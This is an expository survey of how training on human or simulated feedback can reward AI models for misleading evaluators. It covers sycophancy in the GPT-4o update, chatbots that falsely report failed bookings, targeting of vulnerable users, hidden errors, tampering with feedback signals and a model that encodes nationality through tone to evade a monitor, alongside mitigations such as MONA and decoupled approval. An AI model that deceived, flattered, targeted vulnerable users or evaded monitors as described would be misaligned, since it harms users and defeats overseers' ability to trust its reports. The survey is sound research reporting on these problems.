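Training can go wrong even when annotators choose the better answer every time. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a chatbot so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and didn't. Annotators who chose a good answer over a poor one therefore also chose the one that mentioned "AI". The researchers created this link on purpose and leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

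They then put the chatbot through the usual pipeline, using the language model GPT-4.1 in place of the annotators. In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. When people labelled answers in the same way, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. Their choices were reasonable, because the answers that mentioned "AI" were better. But a label records only which answer was preferred, so the reward model learned to reward the word as well. Given two versions of an answer with similar content, it scored the one mentioning "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 19.4% to 100%.

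The answers also got better, so this isn't simply a case of faking, but they came with something the annotators had never asked for. The same method amplified nine other habits with best-of-N, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and expressions of self-preservation.

Hahm and colleagues weakened the link between the word "AI" and better answers, and confirmed that this link had made the word more common. When answers with "AI" were only slightly better than the others, picking the best of 16 still raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share didn't rise. Replacing the reward model didn't help. Four independent reward models all gave lower scores to the word when the content was otherwise similar, but they still selected for it because the better answers contained it. Repeatedly retraining the reward model suppressed the word in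 the fifth round, but the answers then improved more slowly.

Annotators could separate the habit from the quality if they saw two equally good answers, one with the habit and one without. GPT-4.1 preferred the version without "AI" in 79.4% of such pairs. However, the chatbot in this experiment seldom wrote such pairs, and a developer would have to know which habit to look for before constructing them.

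### Do chatbots learn to mislead their judges?

Wen and colleagues found that students accepted more wrong programs after the chatbot was trained. That experiment didn't use a reward model learned from human choices, but a second one, on reading comprehension, did. The chatbot had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them.

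The researchers tried one reward model trained on human verdicts about similar arguments and another trained on public votes between chatbots. In both cases, people approved the chatbot's answers more often after training, though the answers were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. When the chatbot wrote programs, the share rose by 18.3 points. The trained chatbot argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up statistics from economic studies, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

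Wen and colleagues presented this as the unintended result of a standard training pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they ran its code, the trained chatbot gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. They traced this to what they consider major bugs. The reward models did not receive the story, so they could not distinguish a correct argument from a plausible one. The chatbot received only the beginning, and by GPT-4o's estimate, between 86% and 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore do little to make the chatbot's answers more accurate, though it could still make them more convincing.

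Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the second reward model. They switched to a newer chatbot that could take in the full story, gave the story to both the chatbot and the reward model, and had the chatbot reason before answering. The score and the accuracy now rose together, and by the end the chatbot answered more than 70% of the questions correctly, compared with about 50% in the original experiment. They found no support for the original claim in this setting.

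When they kept the newer chatbot and the new instructions but removed the full story again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell. They conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared at that point, but they define it as a rising score with falling accuracy. This definition excludes a chatbot whose score rises while its accuracy stays flat, which would count as reward hacking in the broader sense of scoring well without doing the task. The comparison still shows that most of the gain in accuracy came from restoring the story.

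In their reply, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that many developers shorten inputs to save computing power. They also point out that they never rewarded deception directly. The first point has some force, but the people in their study could at least consult the story. That point also doesn't explain why the chatbot should be unable to read the story. An experiment in which a chatbot has little chance to win approval honestly can't show how often it would act dishonestly if either approach could work.

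Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and their findings don't challenge its result that the readers approved more wrong answers after training. But the findings do give reason to doubt that an ordinary pipeline would have produced an increase anywhere near 24 points.

The programming result also has problems, but they are less serious. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a strict limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues found far less misleading when they rewarded full correctness. If the same limits applied there, the weak reward must have caused much of the difference.

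Both groups accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about whether this experiment shows that ordinary training with annotators leads models to do so.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A reward model that is not given the story is an extreme case of a common problem. Annotators often see only an agent's final message or a summary of its work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when training treats annotators' verdicts as if they had seen everything the agent did.

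In their model, the annotator sees some evidence, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the work by its average value under that belief. Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these averages in place of the true values.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a successful installation is worth 2, a failed one with a visible error is worth 0, and a failed one with a hidden error is worth −1, because the user finds out later. When the annotator sees a short log without errors, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked and a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure. The work then looks to her as if it is worth

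0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4

The evaluator correctly values a visible error at 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she will prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 80% of the time, but would prefer it only 27% of the time if she could see everything. Training on her choices therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*.

The same annotator also undervalues good work. A successful installation with a short log is worth 2, but she estimates its value at 1.4. Suppose the agent can print a long report that proves the installation worked, but doing so wastes time and lowers the value by 0.3. The result is worth only 1.7, but she can see its full value, so she prefers it to the short log. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. A blog post also titled *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives another example, in which a child who is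 supposed to vacuum the house follows the parents around and cleans whichever room they are in.

At least one of the two kinds of error always lies behind the problem. For any system, on average,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

If the system whose work looks best to the annotator isn't the one that does the best work, it looks better than the best system but is worse. The left side of the equation, apparent quality minus actual quality, is therefore larger for the better-looking system. So the annotator must overestimate that system more, underestimate it less, or both. Being underestimated less isn't bad in itself, and it counts as overjustification only when the system sacrifices real value to achieve it.

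Extra comparisons don't solve this problem. In Gao's experiment, more labels brought the reward model closer to the gold scores. Lang and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, and their reward model learns exactly how good the work looks to the annotator. Better data of the same kind would only help a reward model predict that impression more precisely.

An annotator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often this agent hid its errors would discount the short logs by the right amount, so the apparent and true values would agree on average. Deer have had many generations to adjust to stretched roars in this way. But an annotator who keeps believing that four in five clean logs mean success will be wrong more and more often as training teaches the agent to hide its failures.

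Lang and colleagues also looked at whether developers could correct for this by including the annotator's beliefs in the calculation. In some of their small examples, this recovers the true values. In others, different sets of values would lead to the same choices, so no calculation can tell them apart. The correction also assumes that developers know what annotators believe about what they can't see, and Lang and colleagues don't yet have a practical way to find that out.

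## Ratings by users and public votes

Chatbot users rate answers to their own questions, so they know things that a paid annotator can't, such as whether the advice fits their situation. Their ratings are also free and plentiful. But people like to hear that they are right, and a chatbot that learns this can get a good rating without giving a good answer. This is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

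### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

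OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong. OpenAI's training combines several weighted reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update as a whole weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

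An example with invented numbers shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, although the main signal still counts for more than half. Suppose the users' share starts at 20% and two separate changes each add 10 percentage points. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, so a developer who tests them one at a time won't see that together they make the flattering answer win.

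OpenAI suspects something of this kind. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial individually. The company called this an early assessment and gave no weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Most of the tests before release looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's prepared question sets, and the small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

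The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and training had just pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up. Users who reward flattery during training will reward it again in the test. The testers' unease, though vague, was better evidence because the model hadn't been trained to please them.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, a trial phase for volunteers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

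### Training on simulated users

Half a year before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a much stronger version of the same idea in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's answers, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on these ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

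In one setting, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. This case closely resembles the hidden installation error that Lang and colleagues analysed theoretically.

In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them, and others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users preferred encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly. It told them apart by a description of their character, even when the description didn't say that they were gullible. Like the cuckoos that sought out redstart nests with blue eggs, the chatbot fooled more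 receivers by matching its behaviour to the receiver.

A model in training usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Users reveal a lot about themselves when they ask for help, and a chatbot with access to past conversations has even more information about them. Users' knowledge of their own situation makes them better judges of the answers they get, but sharing it with the model also makes them easier to target.

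Harm aimed at a small group of users is hard to see in averages. If a chatbot encouraged harm in 90% of its conversations with the 2% of users who are vulnerable, and in no others, it would do so in 1.8% of all conversations. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often changed very little. They didn't change at all for the therapist model trained with 2% vulnerable users.

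The obvious remedies worked badly. Adding safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to change the therapist's behavior but improved its scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying and began talking people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. A penalty that catches crude fakes more often than subtle ones likewise pushes a model toward the subtle ones.

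These experiments involved no real people. Williams and colleagues decided which users would reward harm, so the experiments show what training can do with such users, not how common they are. The researchers consider the setting where users had a good experience after taking harmful advice unrealistic. The same harms appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these are small and old by current standards. The GPT-4o update provides some evidence from real users that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour agreeable answers, which is the mildest of the effects described here, but it isn't evidence of targeting.

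### How votes become a ranking

Public leaderboards remove some of what a chatbot could exploit. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, anyone can type a question, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The models are anonymous, so the voter can't favour a famous name. The questions are new every day, so a developer can't simply memorise the test.

The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models, but it puts the scores on a larger numerical scale. As in chess ratings, a model that is 100 points ahead of another should beat it about 64% of the time. The formula accounts for each opponent's strength, and it can compare two models that have never met if a chain of other models connects them. It also assumes that the results used are a fair sample of each model's results.

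In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on about two million votes from Chatbot Arena. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model under false names and published only the score of the one they chose to release. They counted ten such versions from Google and 27 from Meta that were tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images.

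Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. Each score is partly luck because it depends on a limited number of votes. Suppose the luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about right for a margin of error of 20. The better of two identical versions will then score about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

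Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models scored between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena, as the site's operator is now called, replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error and so didn't really differ. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score exploits differences due to luck. Arena's better argument is that the effect is small. It calculated that the best of 50 tests would be only about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, and that this excess disappears as new votes arrive. A rough check gives a similar figure. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard deviation is about 6 points, so the best of 50 copies would be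 some 14 points too high. Eleven points correspond to winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%.

Singh and colleagues had given much larger but inconsistent figures. In one place their simulation shows a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and in another about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen. It also said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

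Fresh votes remove the luck, but the developer still benefits from having picked the version voters like best out of 27 that really do differ. Arena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model, but that depends on what voters like. If they prefer long and cheerful answers, the developer will end up choosing a long-winded, cheerful model, and it will keep winning however many fresh votes are collected. This is best-of-N sampling with whole models in place of answers and the public in place of the reward model.

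Companies can also train on data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. When they raised the share of the site's data in a small model's training from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. It does suggest that a model can get better at the questions people ask on the site without getting much better in general.

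### The other Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a version named Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard, but it was not the version Meta had released. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Meta acknowledged entering an "experimental chat version". The leaderboard site published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

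The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and they changed their rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit". The Decoder reported that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

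Neighbouring models often differ by only a few points, so a gap of thirty places is smaller than it sounds. Still, the case shows that a developer can tune a model to voters' taste and win votes that the ordinary version wouldn't have won.

The site had by then built a correction for style, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain. It gives style its own share of the credit for each win. The log-odds that answer A beats answer B become

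s_A − s_B + g × (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B) + …

where the s terms are the models' scores and g, which is the same for all models, measures how much voters reward length. The dots stand for similar terms for headings, bold type and lists. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra words matter when the rival answer has 20 and hardly at all when it has 500. If a model wins mainly by writing more, the g term absorbs those wins and the model's own score falls.

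Length mattered far more than formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports coefficients of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headings, with the features converted to a common unit. One unit of extra length would raise an equally good answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

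This correction discounts exaggeration, as deer may do when they hear stretched roars, but it can't separate padding from substance. A longer answer may win because it explains each step, and then the correction removes credit the model earned. Li and colleagues say they would need randomised trials to separate the effects of padding and substance.

The style correction also covers only the features on its list. It moved the experimental version of Maverick from second place to fifth, still far above the released version. Either the experimental version was better, or it pleased voters in ways the list missed. Arena later added emojis and tone to the list, and Maverick dropped in rank. In that analysis, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The list will presumably keep growing, since each correction gives developers a reason to look for something else that voters like.

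### Moving the person who rates

A sycophantic chatbot adjusts its answer to suit the user. A chatbot could also argue until the user agrees with its answer, and there is now good evidence on how much chatbots can change people's views.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by about 8 points, though they had chosen the topics and prepared for weeks. None of the 275 people who competed with the AI in these experiments did clearly better than it.

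The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Changing someone's mind about a policy doesn't necessarily mean winning an undeserved rating, since people can be persuaded of something true by good arguments and rate the conversation highly for that reason. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people to rate their partners, which gives more direct evidence about undeserved ratings. People rated the unrestricted AI almost 12 points higher than the restricted one, both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. False claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as true ones were. The share of a partner's claims that were false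 had almost no correlation (0.05) with the impression that the partner had lied or made things up.

These are correlations, and nobody in the study was grading a piece of work, but the results fit the leaderboard finding about length. If people reward the amount of information and can't tell which of it is false, a chatbot can raise its ratings by saying more, whether or not what it adds is true.

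The AI also increased donations when the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers asked again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for politics, but it doesn't make ratings more reliable, because users press the thumbs-up button at the end of the conversation, when the effect is near its peak.

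A chatbot that slips its arguments into ordinary use seems to persuade people much less than one that argues openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. So a chatbot probably can't change a user's settled opinions much during ordinary use. Ratings are easier to influence, because the user usually has no settled opinion of an answer before reading it, and because a sycophantic chatbot doesn't need to change anybody's mind.

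Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) examined manipulation, meaning influence that gets round a person's reasoning. Its nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Participants either read one-sided information cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations and not to deceive in others. The model used such tactics when told to, and it was able to change what people believed and did.

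How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how well it succeeded. If a developer cleaned up user ratings with a filter that counts such tactics in a chatbot's answers, the filter could therefore miss the conversations that influenced people most. The results also differed between subjects and countries, so a check that works with one group of raters may fail with another. The study doesn't show that training on ratings would lead a model to manipulate, because the researchers gave the model that goal.

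### Feedback that costs the user something

Users also send signals to chatbots, but these often don't reflect what they mean. Many systems learn from how long people stay, and people stay for things they don't value. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out what it takes for a user to correct this.

One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. If one of those songs starts, she keeps listening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calm piece is worth 5 to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 4, but she listens to the singer's song for twice as long. The service maximises listening time, and most of its users do want the singer, so it plays the singer first.

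She can teach it otherwise by refusing the song. That loses her 4 now and gains her 1 on every later piece. In Shirali's model it pays only if she looks far enough ahead, and her horizon, counted in pieces of music, has to exceed

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

where r_b is the value of calm music and r_a that of the singer. Here this comes to 5. If she is less patient, she listens to the singer, and the service never finds out what she wanted.

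Now give her a button that says "not interested" and takes a little effort, worth c, to press. The horizon she needs becomes

(r_b − k × r_a + c) / (r_b − r_a)

where k is the time she spends on calm music divided by the time she spends on the singer, here one half. If c is 0.2, the result is 3.2 instead of 5. The button helps because it separates the message from the listening. Pressing it shows the service what kind of user she is, since someone who wanted the singer wouldn't press it. She can then go on enjoying some of the singer's songs while the message gets through. She does have to refuse slightly more than half of them. Otherwise the service would know exactly what she wanted and play the singer anyway, because she stays twice as long.

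Shirali presents this as costly signalling, but in the formula a larger cost c only lengthens the horizon the user needs, and the button works best when c is close to zero. The click is believable because a fan of the singer would lose by pressing the button, which is the differential trade-off again.

The model assumes that users know what is good for them and that the service knows how each kind of user behaves. Shirali didn't test it on people. It fits a user who keeps returning to a flattering chatbot and knows that it isn't doing her any good, but not a traveller who wrongly believes the chatbot has booked her flight, because she has no reason to press the button.

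## Approval given before the act or after its consequences

A traveller who wrongly believes that a chatbot has booked her flight will find out at the airport, and her rating would be very different if the developer asked for it then. Developers can delay the judgement in this way, or move it earlier by having somebody judge a proposed action before the system takes it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give an example that suits both approaches. A customer asks an online shop's assistant for a television with 8K resolution, and none of the shop's three televisions has it. If the assistant says so, she leaves with nothing. If it claims that one of them does, she buys it and is happy until she unpacks it. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1 and no television 0. If the false claim leaves her 90% sure, the purchase looks to her at the end of the chat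 as if it is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

So the lie scores 0.8 higher than the honest answer if she rates the assistant straight away, and 1 lower if she rates it after delivery. She has read the whole conversation, unlike an annotator who sees only part of an agent's work, but she is mistaken about what will happen next.

### Asking before acting

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action their overseer would approve of most, instead of the one they expect to earn the best rating later. These actions can be very different. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) discusses the concern that a personal assistant could learn to make its user easier to please. The shop's assistant might spend a year talking its customer out of caring about resolution. Her later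 ratings would be excellent, but she would reject the plan if somebody described it to her today.

The safest procedure is for the agent to describe an action, wait for a person to score it, and only then act, because the act can't distort a score already given. But somebody would have to answer every proposal before the agent could proceed, so Uesato and colleagues looked for similar protection that lets the person answer in her own time. In their method, decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently at each step. It carries out one and asks about the other, and training uses only the score for the action it asked about.

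Suppose the assistant can either recommend honestly, which the overseer scores at 8, or tamper with the rating form, which she scores at 2. Tampering adds 10 to the next score the form records. If training scores the action the assistant took, tampering gets 12 and honesty gets 8. Now suppose the assistant tampers half the time, but asks the overseer to score a proposed action drawn independently of the one it took. Tampering then raises the average score of either proposal by 5, so honesty gets 13 and tampering gets 7, the same 6-point gap as in the overseer's own scores.

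Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples and the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push, encoded its feedback. An agent with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. One that learned from approval of each action did so in 18%, and decoupling reduced this to 6%. An agent whose rewards didn't pass through the blocks also disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so that is probably about the rate of accidental tampering. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval of each action, because an agent that optimizes only for approval of its next action has no reason to look for the blocks. It tampered only when they were in its way.

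A tampering detector did much worse. When the researchers penalised an agent trained on ordinary rewards each time the detector fired, it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The approval in these experiments came from a program whose judgments were accurate. The proof that decoupling works also assumes that tampering raises the score of every proposal equally. But a sales pitch might persuade the overseer that sales pitches are good for customers. That would raise the score of sales pitches in particular, and decoupling wouldn't cancel the increase.

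### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply early approval to language models. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

Suppose the assistant first summarises what the customer wants and then recommends a television, and the shop scores the recommendation by how well it fits the summary. A faithful summary includes her need for 8K, while a vague one mentions only a sharp picture, which any of the televisions will provide. The overseer gives the faithful summary 0.8 and the vague one 0.7. The recommendation gets 0.2 after the faithful summary and 1 after the vague one. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the summary credit for what follows, so the vague summary wins by 1.7 to 1. MONA counts only the overseer's score for the summary, so the faithful one wins by 0.8 to 0.7.

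In general, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses a step to maximize

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for this step, r₂ the reward for the next, and γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA chooses it to maximize

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the step's immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer thinks will help. To train it, developers cut each recorded run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and then use an ordinary training algorithm. The approval mustn't depend on what actually happened afterwards.

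This is attractive because the overseer doesn't have to spot the trick. Even if she had thought the two summaries equally good, MONA would have given the assistant no reason to prefer the vague one.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same step-by-step rewards for both. In the first, a small Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model marked the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model responded to a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times. The test used a list that was already in order, so the model's program could pass by returning its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower in training but did better on held-out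 tests. The setting was rather artificial, because the researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers so that training would have something to improve.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. With ordinary training, the model beat that limit, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model stayed near 0.4, and changing the nationality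 on the form didn't affect its decisions.

The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still used tone.

The third setting was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released data for a neural-network version of this task. The agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training. After MONA, it cheated in none and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

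### What early approval gives up

An overseer who can't wait for the outcome might want to simulate it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans. A fixed copy of the model made the decision, and they used its result as the approval for the summary. The cheating came back because the summary's tone swayed the copy too. Asking better forecasters can fail in a similar way. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden code, correctly predict a high reward, and lead her to approve a trick she hadn't seen.

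MONA therefore limits the agent to actions its overseer can recognise as useful. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned that move, because nobody would have approved it in advance. MONA can still do more than imitate people. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do from each resulting position, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. But in January 2025 they advised against using MONA on AI systems at the time, because they thought the risks were too small to justify the loss in performance.

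The loss may be larger when the overseer is imperfect. The 99.9% in the grid came from approval the researchers calculated from a perfect solution. When Heath replaced it with a learned overseer, the best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so we can't tell from this result whether a learned overseer would prevent cheating in a competent agent.

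MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. In the shop, the false claim about 8K takes one message. An overseer who can't look up the specifications may approve it, and training will then reward similar messages. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting an agent explain its action before the overseer judges it, but they warn that this gives the agent another chance to mislead her. They advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. A fourteen-minute conversation would be a poor choice of step, because an AI system has changed people's minds about a policy in that time.

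### Wanting to deserve approval

With MONA, the overseer is outside the system and can be swayed by a persuasive argument. Steven Byrnes, who studies human motivation for ideas about how to make AI safe, thinks people sometimes have an overseer in their own heads. In 2025 he proposed that the human brain has a built-in reward for approval. We feel good when someone who matters to us is pleased with us, and we can feel this even when we only imagine what they would think. He attributes this partly to cells in the hypothalamus, but that is still a hypothesis.

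In 2026 he connected this idea with Christiano's. His argument also works for a human salesman who learned the trade from a woman he greatly admires, and who cares about honesty because she does. He would love to hear her praise him for it, and he wants to deserve that praise. He could lie to a customer about the television and tell his mentor a nicer story afterwards, but then he wouldn't deserve her approval. He imagines her disgust while he is still considering the plan, so the plan already feels bad and he drops it, even if he is sure that she would never find out.

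Byrnes doesn't expect ordinary rewards to produce this. He thinks that if somebody secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot seemed to follow the rules, the robot would learn to want to be noticed following them.

Some people behave like the salesman, so the arrangement is possible in at least one kind of capable mind. Byrnes has strong doubts about whether it would hold in a very capable AI. An AI would need a learned stand-in for the overseer, and the stand-in might come to approve of things that the real person wouldn't, which she could correct only if she found out. The stand-in would also have trouble judging plans that the overseer couldn't understand, which are the plans people would most want a very capable AI for. And an AI might be able to edit the stand-in, whereas the salesman can't easily rewrite his conscience. Byrnes expects powerful future AI to lack this kind of reward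 by default and to pursue its goals ruthlessly, but he doesn't know whether adding this reward would work.

### Waiting for the television to arrive

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Liang and colleagues tested a version of this idea that avoids the wait by having a language model simulate what happens after the conversation.

The model played a customer who visited two shops, talked to the assistant in each, decided whether to buy anything, and said which shop had served it better. With immediate feedback, it answered right after the conversations. With hindsight, it first learned whether the item it had bought met its requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 of these choices for training in each of three settings (shopping, restaurants and online courses) and trained small Llama models on them.

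Hindsight should help because the assistant's claims can change what the customer believes about a television, but not the simulated outcome of buying it. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate for hindsight to help. Its errors are the same whatever the assistant claims, so the assistant can't gain by causing them.

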